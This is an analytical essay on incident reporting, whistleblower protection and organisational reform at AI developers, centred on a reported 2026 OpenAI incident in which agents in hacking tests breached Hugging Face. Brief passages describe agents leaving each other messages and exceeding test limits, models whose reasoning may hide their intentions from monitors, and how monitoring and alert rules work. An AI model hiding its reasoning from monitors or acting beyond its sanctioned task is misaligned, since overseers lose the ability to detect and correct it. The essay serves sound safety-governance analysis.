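Suppose five people at an AI developer notice the same flaw in a test environment, and each independently has a 40% chance of reporting it. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%, so the company has about a 92% chance of hearing about the flaw. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 10%, the company's chance of hearing about it falls to about 41%.

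If the company has 100 such flaws a year, about 8 stay hidden at the higher reporting rate. If punishment frightens everyone but also makes them careful enough to cut the flaws to 75, about 44 stay hidden. Punishment would have to prevent about 87 of the 100 flaws to bring the number of hidden ones back down to 8.

Colleagues don't really decide independently whether to report a problem. If all five followed the same manager's lead, so that either all of them reported the flaw or none did, a 40% chance of reporting would give the company a 40% chance of hearing about it, however many people had seen it. One intimidating manager can therefore keep a whole team from reporting a flaw.

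### Evidence from hospitals and aviation

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors on eight nursing units in two American hospitals. Units whose nurses rated their manager and teamwork more highly had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, observed the units and interviewed staff. He found that people on some units talked openly about mistakes, while on others they feared blame. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal errors and might not have been making more of them.

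That conclusion is plausible, but it comes from only eight units, and Edmondson reached it after the data had contradicted her first idea. The counts also included errors that investigators found in patients' charts, so they did not depend only on what nurses chose to report. Nobody knows how many errors each unit made. The study is still a good reason for a board not to reward the team with the fewest reported incidents.

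Aviation goes further by offering people something in return for reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports a year later.

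Pilots, controllers and others have since sent NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about two million reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA gives people who report a limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification,
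- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years, and
- the pilot can prove that they reported the event within ten days.

An AI developer could copy the ten-day rule. It would have given OpenAI's on-call staff a reason to write down, within ten days, what they saw on 27 June and why they advised continuing. That deadline would have fallen on 7 July, the day the hacking tests resumed.

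The number of reports shows that people use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented or, if reporting is voluntary, how common a problem is. Denmark provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to 40 or 50. The number of actual incidents is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so most of the increase probably came from controllers reporting more of them, though the duty to report may have mattered as much as the protection.

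In 2016, Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust that provides mental health and community care around Liverpool, tried a broader approach that Dekker calls a restorative just culture. After an incident, managers ask who was hurt, what those people need and who should provide it before they consider which rule somebody broke. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the change using staff interviews and the trust's records. Reports of adverse events rose, while suspensions and dismissals fell. The paper estimated a benefit of about £2.5 million a year, roughly 1% of the trust's costs.

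The evaluation had no comparison trust. Mersey Care was also acquiring other services at the time, so its figures are hard to compare from year to year. The researchers credited half of the savings of about £5 million to the new approach, but that share was more a judgement than a measurement. Mersey Care's chief executive and head of workforce were among the authors, as was Dekker, the best-known advocate of the approach. The results are encouraging, but too uncertain for another hospital to count on saving £2.5 million.

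There is limited evidence on how prosecution affects reporting, though opinions about it are strong. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught reported the mistake herself. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and she received three years' probation. The American Nurses Association warned that such prosecutions could discourage reporting. That seems likely, but the association was making a prediction, and surveys that ask nurses what they would do next time only record their intentions. If reports fell after one conviction, it would also be hard to tell whether the conviction was the cause or whether staffing or reporting software had changed.

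Air traffic controllers' incident reports fell by about half after Dutch prosecutors brought a case against controllers over a 1998 near miss on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, according to Bert Ruitenberg (2002) of the international controllers' federation. This is the best-known figure, but it is one count from an organisation that opposed the prosecution. Like the rest of the evidence, it better supports the claim that protecting staff who report problems leads to more reports than the claim that more reports lead to less harm.

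### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which carried out the outside review. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they followed the company's rules and norms in place at the time, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

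OpenAI's first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, and OpenAI replied the next day. In the reply, reported most fully in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. The company said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas.

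*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, responds to a different accusation against each of them. Their social media posts add what they say OpenAI told them.

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he says the company gave this reason orally and not in writing. His answer is that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation, and that he made every effort to follow them.
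- **Balesni** was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports his account that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The letter says he kept his managers informed, coordinated with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
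- **Wang** says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI has not published its evidence. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. This account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting.

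The company's inquiry reportedly began with a press leak. On 1 September *The Information* published an article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design is said to make its reasoning harder to monitor. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the July incident. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The security staff reportedly found that some chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. The three deny being the article's source and say it damaged their own work.

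OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. Its model designs are worth a great deal to competitors, and weeks earlier an OpenAI engineer had been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. The disappearing messages are also a fair concern. State attorneys general had told the company in August to preserve its records, so staff who worked on the incident should not have discussed it in chats that deleted themselves. But the dates and contents of these chats are not public, and many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy.

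The researchers' denial is also narrower than it may sound. They say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), but their letter says that Balesni did share material after removing sensitive details. Both statements can be true only if the remaining material was not confidential under OpenAI's rules, and the company may have considered it confidential.

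Koch and his two co-authors, each of whom helps AI whistleblowers or has worked at an AI laboratory, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. The timing was awkward, since Sam Altman had publicly backed "employee-like access" for evaluators on 12 September, and two days before the dismissals the company had signed a White House accord that committed it to working with an outside evaluator. But a company can promise evaluators access and still expect its staff to use agreed channels. The argument holds only if Korbak and Balesni used those channels, or if there were none.

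#### What would settle the dispute

Someone independent, with access to the company's files, could probably resolve most of this in a few weeks. They would need:

- the written rules on outside contact that applied on the day of each message, and proof that staff had received them,
- OpenAI's agreement with METR, which would show what Korbak had permission to discuss,
- the messages themselves, or copies kept by the people who received them,
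- Balesni's exchanges with his managers, executives and board members about his work with other companies,
- the IT department's record of Wang's request, and a log of which emails she opened and when,
- notes of the dismissal meetings, including who made each decision and whether any of the three had criticised that person, and
- examples of how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things but had not raised safety concerns.

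How OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing may matter most. If dozens of people sent similar messages and OpenAI dismissed only three prominent safety advocates, its explanation would look weak even if the three had technically broken a rule. The explanation would look much stronger if OpenAI had dismissed people in sales or engineering for the same conduct.

The answer may also differ among the three. If the logs show that Wang opened one email by mistake and reported it within minutes, that would count as human error under most just-culture tests. It would still be unclear whether Korbak sent METR something he shouldn't have.

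Twenty House Democrats put several of these questions to Altman in a letter on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November. Like Casar's earlier letters, this one cannot compel an answer, so a regulator or a court is more likely to get the documents.

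#### Why silence spreads even if OpenAI is right

OpenAI's other employees can't see the file either. They know that three safety researchers who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs suddenly, and they have to guess the rule from that.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks there is a 10% chance that the company punishes critics. The engineer also thinks such a company would have a 50% chance in any given year of suddenly dismissing several safety staff without explanation, while a fair company would have a 5% chance. After seeing such dismissals, the engineer should raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%. This holds even if the dismissals were justified, because the engineer has no way to tell. An independently verified explanation would bring the estimate back down.

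An unclear rule makes this worse, because employees who don't know which messages to an evaluator are forbidden will probably stop sending the permitted ones too. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers at OpenAI are already afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying this, and no published survey of OpenAI's staff confirms it. They also ask the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.

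The dispute also resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two cases don't prove that OpenAI retaliates against critics, but the company has had more than two years to publish a rule that would prevent such disputes.

### What the law protects

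AI staff have been asking for better protection since at least June 2024, when current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation. The next month, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). California has since passed a law protecting AI staff, but Congress has not.

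| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate |
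| California's general whistleblower law, in force | Employees in any industry | Anything they reasonably believe is illegal | Government bodies, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill | Current and former AI workers | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Congress, federal agencies, or people inside the company |

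Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and pass reports to directors at least every quarter.

The monthly updates matter because people stop reporting problems if nothing happens. The two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about monitoring months before the July incident. House Democrats noted that the company did not mention those warnings when it replied on 31 August to a congressman's questions about the incident. An engineer who read that might reasonably doubt that reporting a problem is worth the effort.

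SB 53 also has large gaps. It protects safety staff, but not an ordinary engineer who notices a problem. The danger reported must also come from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a very high threshold. The researcher who noticed in May that agents were leaving each other messages could hardly have claimed to meet it. The law therefore helps least with early, ambiguous warnings, when acting on them would take the least effort. Safety staff can avoid the catastrophic-risk threshold by reporting a breach of SB 53 itself, such as the company not following its published safety framework. A detailed framework gives them more to report than a vague one.

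SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports does not include outside evaluators or journalists. Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably held the kind of job SB 53 covers, but the law would not protect their messages to METR or Greenblatt as such. It might protect concerns they raised with managers or directors, if those concerns were serious enough. Evaluators now do some of the work that a regulator would do in an older industry, but none of the AI laws listed here protects talking to them.

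The Senate bill would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would cover serious dangers well short of a catastrophe. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. Grassley is also worried about restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, which his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes as discouraging staff from approaching the government. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had backed the bill, but it was still in its first committee in June 2026.

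Even if the bill passes, a dismissed worker would have to file a complaint and might wait years for a result. Their colleagues will decide whether to speak up long before then, so it is mostly up to the company to keep staff willing to report problems.

### Disciplining someone who has raised safety concerns

People who raise safety concerns sometimes break rules too, and a company must be able to discipline them. It needs a disciplinary procedure that would catch retaliation, and colleagues must be able to see that it would. The board should adopt this procedure before it has a particular person in mind.

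1. **Check for earlier concerns.** Before dismissing anyone, the personnel department finds out whether they have raised a safety concern or helped an investigation in the past two years. If they have, the steps below apply.
2. **Contain the risk without deciding the case.** If the company fears a leak, it can suspend the person's access on full pay within the hour. It should also preserve the evidence on both sides, including anything that might help the employee.
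3. **Appoint an independent reviewer.** The board's safety committee chooses someone from outside the company, such as a retired judge or an employment lawyer who has never worked for it. Managers whom the employee has criticised take no part. At OpenAI, the committee would also have to exclude any director who had worked with Balesni on his agreement between companies, since that director could be a witness.
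4. **Give written reasons.** The employee receives a document that states the rule, what they did, when they did it and what the evidence is. "Breach of trust" is not a reason, because nobody can answer it.
5. **Let the employee reply.** They get at least two weeks, access to the relevant messages and someone to advise them. They can name witnesses, including people at an outside evaluator.
6. **Compare like with like.** The reviewer decides whether the employee broke a rule they could have known about, and whether the company would have dismissed a person who did the same thing but had never raised a concern. If the answer to either question is no, the dismissal doesn't go ahead.
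7. **Tell the staff.** The company publishes the rule, the general kind of conduct and the reviewer's conclusion. It leaves out private details unless the employee agrees to include them, and it doesn't stop the employee from giving their own account.

The most obvious abuse is for someone who expects to lose their job to file a safety complaint to delay it. The reviewer can look at the dates, and a few more weeks of full pay cost an AI developer very little. A harder problem is that the company pays the reviewer. The company should fix the fee in advance and let the reviewer report to the whole committee, but some employees will still be suspicious.

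The procedure also needs a published rule on contact with outside evaluators, because the sixth step is impossible without one. The rule should list what staff may discuss freely, what needs approval and what they may never share, such as model weights or customers' data. It should name a person who answers questions within one working day, since an investigation like the one in August can't wait a week for permission. Staff should use channels that keep a copy of every message, which protects them as much as the company. Evaluators should get a copy of the rule so that they can refuse material they shouldn't have.

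An employee who asked before acting and followed the answer should not be disciplined, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. If an employee makes an honest mistake in a case the rule doesn't clearly cover, the company should correct the rule and explain it to them. The company should also state plainly in the rule that nobody needs permission to talk to a regulator.

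## Changing the organisation: authority to stop work, outside checks and regulation

An organisation can hear about a problem and still fail to fix it. In October 2002, foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and dented part of a booster rocket. NASA managers told the team in charge of the tank to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, then postponed the deadline until after the planned return of another shuttle, Columbia. Columbia launched in January 2003. Foam from the same part of its own tank knocked a hole in its wing, and all seven astronauts died on the way home.

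NASA had a report, an owner and a date, but nobody had made the next launch depend on the answer.

### Turning a finding into a reform

Investigators often recommend changes that are easy to agree to but have little effect. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations made after serious incidents at hospitals in Victoria, Australia. They rated only 8% as strong, roughly meaning that the change would make the error harder to commit, as redesigned equipment does. Nearly half were weak, such as more training or a new written policy, which work only if people remember them.

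For the July incident, the weak recommendation would be to "improve communication between teams". OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' message board in June, and the leaders who handled the takeover of the software store in July did not. A stronger reform might look like this:

- **Failed control:** nobody had to review recent alerts before restarting a test after a breach.
- **New control:** the software that launches tests refuses to restart one until a named director has signed a file containing every alert from the past 30 days.
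- **Owner:** the head of research, who controls the tests and their schedule.
- **Budget:** two engineers for three months, and an accepted delay of a day or two at each restart.
- **Deadline:** 1 October, with no hacking tests until then.
- **Verification:** auditors who do not report to the head of research plant a harmless fake alert, ask for a restart, and check whether the alert turns up in the file. They repeat this twice a year.

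The budget has to include the delay, because managers will try to make up the lost time later. The ban on testing until the repair is finished matters even more, because it gives the head of research, who wants the tests to run, a reason to finish it.

### What organisations learn from failure

Organisations seem to learn from failures, at least where failures are hard to hide. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past errors had a wider mix of causes went on to have fewer accidents, probably because varied causes push investigators beyond simple explanations such as blaming the pilot. The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, while generalists learned more from other airlines' experience and from better technology.

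*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examines the record of orbital rocket launches, which begins in 1957. It found that launch organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned.

These studies measured later failures but not what each organisation had changed, so a board can't use them to choose a reform. AI developers may also find it harder to learn from failures, because their failures can be less obvious than a rocket explosion. OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to recognise its own agents' part in it. People can also take the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't, apparently because the near misses made the danger feel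 smaller. The foam that hit Atlantis probably had this effect on NASA.

### Three reforms and what lasted

#### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, every American utility with a reactor feared that another accident anywhere might close all their plants. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

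In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees gave INPO much of the credit for the industry's improvement, but he also described a case where peer pressure was not enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and top executives left.

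American reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. This measures output, but plants that run reliably also tend to have fewer emergencies. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident too, so INPO's share of the improvement is unknown. Neither the NRC nor INPO noticed that leaking acid was eating a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio before workers found the hole in 2002.

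INPO still inspects plants. AI developers could copy it, but competition between them would make this hard. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a control room. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let each other's engineers inspect their training runs.

#### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the managers who ran the shuttle programme also decided which safety requirements they could waive. In 2003 it recommended giving the sole power to grant waivers to an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

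By 2005 NASA had given the job to its chief engineer, who appointed experts to rule on particular technical subjects. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon replaced this system with one that works through the engineering managers at NASA's centres. Engineers, safety officers and medical officers outside a project's chain of command can still object to the project manager's decision and appeal as far as the administrator.

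The new arrangement had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery flew safely. People can disagree about the decision, but the public knows who made it, who objected and why. Nobody outside OpenAI knows all of this about the restart on 7 July.

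The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

#### Microsoft after the Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts set up to study major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

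Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. From July 2024, a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses depended on their work on security. Nadella also asked for a smaller bonus for the year just ended, and the board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. But his total pay that year rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. The cut was about 7% of that total, so an executive comparing the two figures would still put the share price first.

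Microsoft kept publishing progress reports, and in April 2025 it said that five of its 28 security objectives were nearly complete. The figure is believable because it is unflattering. But no outside body with the review board's authority could verify it, because the Trump administration had dismissed the board's members in January. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through Microsoft's SharePoint software, after an initial fix proved incomplete. The attack affected copies that customers ran on their own servers, so it doesn't show that the reforms to Microsoft's cloud services failed.

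INPO has probably lasted longest because a bad grade costs money and embarrasses a chief executive in front of people whose opinions they value, and because it is backed by a regulator that can close the plant. NASA's authority survived a change of administrator because it had its own budget and a right of appeal. The outside body that had demanded Microsoft's reforms disappeared within a year, leaving the company to assess its own work.

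### What OpenAI has changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that used its most capable models and could execute code or reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

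Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might be capable of critically dangerous hacking, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many workloads involving Astra and hacking research were still on hold in mid-August.

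A company that stops profitable work because its own rule requires it deserves some credit. OpenAI said it was strengthening its research environments and seeking more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it published no threshold for ending the pause that outsiders could check. They therefore can't tell whether the pause ended after two weeks because these improvements were complete or because the company wanted to resume.

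OpenAI's other changes were at very different stages when it published its reports in late August:

| Change | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Required for all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Severe alerts | Responders expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
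| Tools to find and halt tests across the company | In development |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| List of behaviours that staff must escalate | In development |
| Who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart | Promised, with no roles published |

#### Wider monitoring

Monitoring is the most expensive of these changes. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and flag anything suspicious for a slower automated review of the model's actions and written reasoning.

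The system depends partly on that reasoning being an honest and readable account of what the model is doing. Forlini notes that other research, including some by Anthropic, has found that it isn't always. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. But according to Koch and his co-authors, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes that model as harder to monitor. OpenAI has since released Astra, so although it has extended its monitoring, part of that monitoring may work less well on this model. In October, METR reported gaps in the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July.

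#### The 30-minute rule

The expectation that responders pause a run after 30 minutes may be the best of the reforms, because staff now need a reason to continue, and being unsure is no longer enough. On 27 June, they would have needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors noticing something, so a dangerous run might continue for about an hour before anyone stopped it, whereas the agents took days to get into Hugging Face.

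The rule depends on what counts as a false alert. A tired engineer could easily have called the 27 June alert false, since a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking. OpenAI should define an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or stayed within the test's written limits.

False alarms will also weaken the rule. Suppose the monitors examine 100,000 runs a week, of which ten are dangerous. If they catch nine of those and wrongly flag one in every thousand harmless runs, about 100 of the 109 alerts staff receive each week will be false. After a month, people will start clearing alerts by habit. OpenAI's several stages of checking should reduce the number of false alarms, but the company hasn't published its false alarm rate. Its board should ask for that figure every month, along with how many runs staff paused and how long each decision took.

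At OpenAI, responders who receive a severe alert "have the option" to end an experiment and are "expected to" pause it when they can't rule out the danger. The second phrase is stronger, but neither quite imposes a duty. Engineers need to know that nobody will hold it against them if they stop an expensive run and turn out to be wrong.

#### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the incident. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that the team still existed, with research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted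 that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Neither side disputes that responsibility for subjects such as biology and hacking now sits with senior staff in existing teams, whether or not "disbanded" is the right word for the change. This could work well, since specialists may better understand the dangers in their own field. But it could also repeat the summer's failure, when nobody put together what different groups knew. A board should ask whether Jain sees every serious finding from all the subjects and can stop a run even if the head of research objects, which matters more than the team's name.

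### What a regulator can require

Company fines are simple but often too small to matter. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, 30,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Larger fines may get a board's attention, but the company still decides what to change.

A regulator can instead order specific reforms as part of a settlement, as the FTC often does. But an order to hire an outside assessor achieves little if the company picks the assessor and the assessor relies on what managers say. The FTC's privacy settlement with Facebook, which became final in 2012, required the company to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period ending in early 2017. During that period, Facebook had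 learned that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed stricter terms.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies under the plan, to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. Assigning evaluators is a good idea because a firm that depends on a client for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The plan also includes civil penalties for false statements.

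#### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

Unlike a visiting inspector, an embedded evaluator works inside the company for months, with access much like an employee's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long done something similar, stationing its own inspectors at nuclear plants. It normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

An embedded evaluator could have seen the June alert at OpenAI and asked why the test was still running. The reviewers from METR and Redwood arrived only after the damage. But if embedding is voluntary, the company can end it when it becomes uncomfortable, and evaluators who want to keep their access may soften what they write. A legal right of access and a right to report directly to a regulator would protect evaluators better than a contract.

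Evaluators also need the power to impose a delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework built around a compulsory test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before a developer releases a model. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would approve models by default. The institute suggests that with only about five leading developers, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to create a new private industry for them. A pre-release test would also have missed the July incident, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

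#### Publicity

Publicising penalties costs little, and the evidence that it works is unusually good. Matthew Johnson was able to isolate the effect of workplace-safety press releases in his study because the agency issued them only for penalties above around $40,000, and penalties just below that cut-off were for similar conduct. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Employers seem to have improved mainly because they feared how their own workers would react.

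That explanation fits AI developers, who compete for a small number of researchers. However, most of the firms in Johnson's study were obscure, so the press release told people something new, whereas people in AI already knew about Hugging Face by the end of July. A regulator would add more by publishing information companies would rather keep quiet, such as near misses, missed repair deadlines, and how each developer scored on the same inspection. Keeping INPO's grades secret may help chief executives be frank with one another, but it prevents anyone else from using them.

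### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control in the accord:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and makes sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
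2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the repairs happen.

This structure is sensible and close to what the EU code of practice recommends. If all four layers had been working at OpenAI in May, somebody would probably have noticed that its monitoring did not cover the hacking tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

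Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirement. By Bovens's definition, it adds little external accountability, because no outside body can make a signatory explain itself and then impose a consequence. It is also about a page long and leaves many details unspecified, so a company could choose a friendly auditor, keep the findings private and still say that it had complied.

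David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". Koch and his co-authors object that voluntary rules let a company disclose what suits it. They point out that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman said of such delays that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

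Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than it could control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it rolled back that commitment in February 2026. OpenAI kept a similar promise over Astra in August. Outsiders could not know in advance which company would keep its promise, and they had no remedy when Anthropic withdrew its commitment.

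### Amodei's proposals for binding rules

Two months after signing the accord, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider control of the pace of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

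The power to block training is the one that would have mattered in July, because it would apply even to a model that never leaves the laboratory. Managers who skip a check usually do so because a competitor might get ahead, and a waiting period that applies to every developer would reduce that risk. It would also give evaluators a fixed amount of time to do their work.

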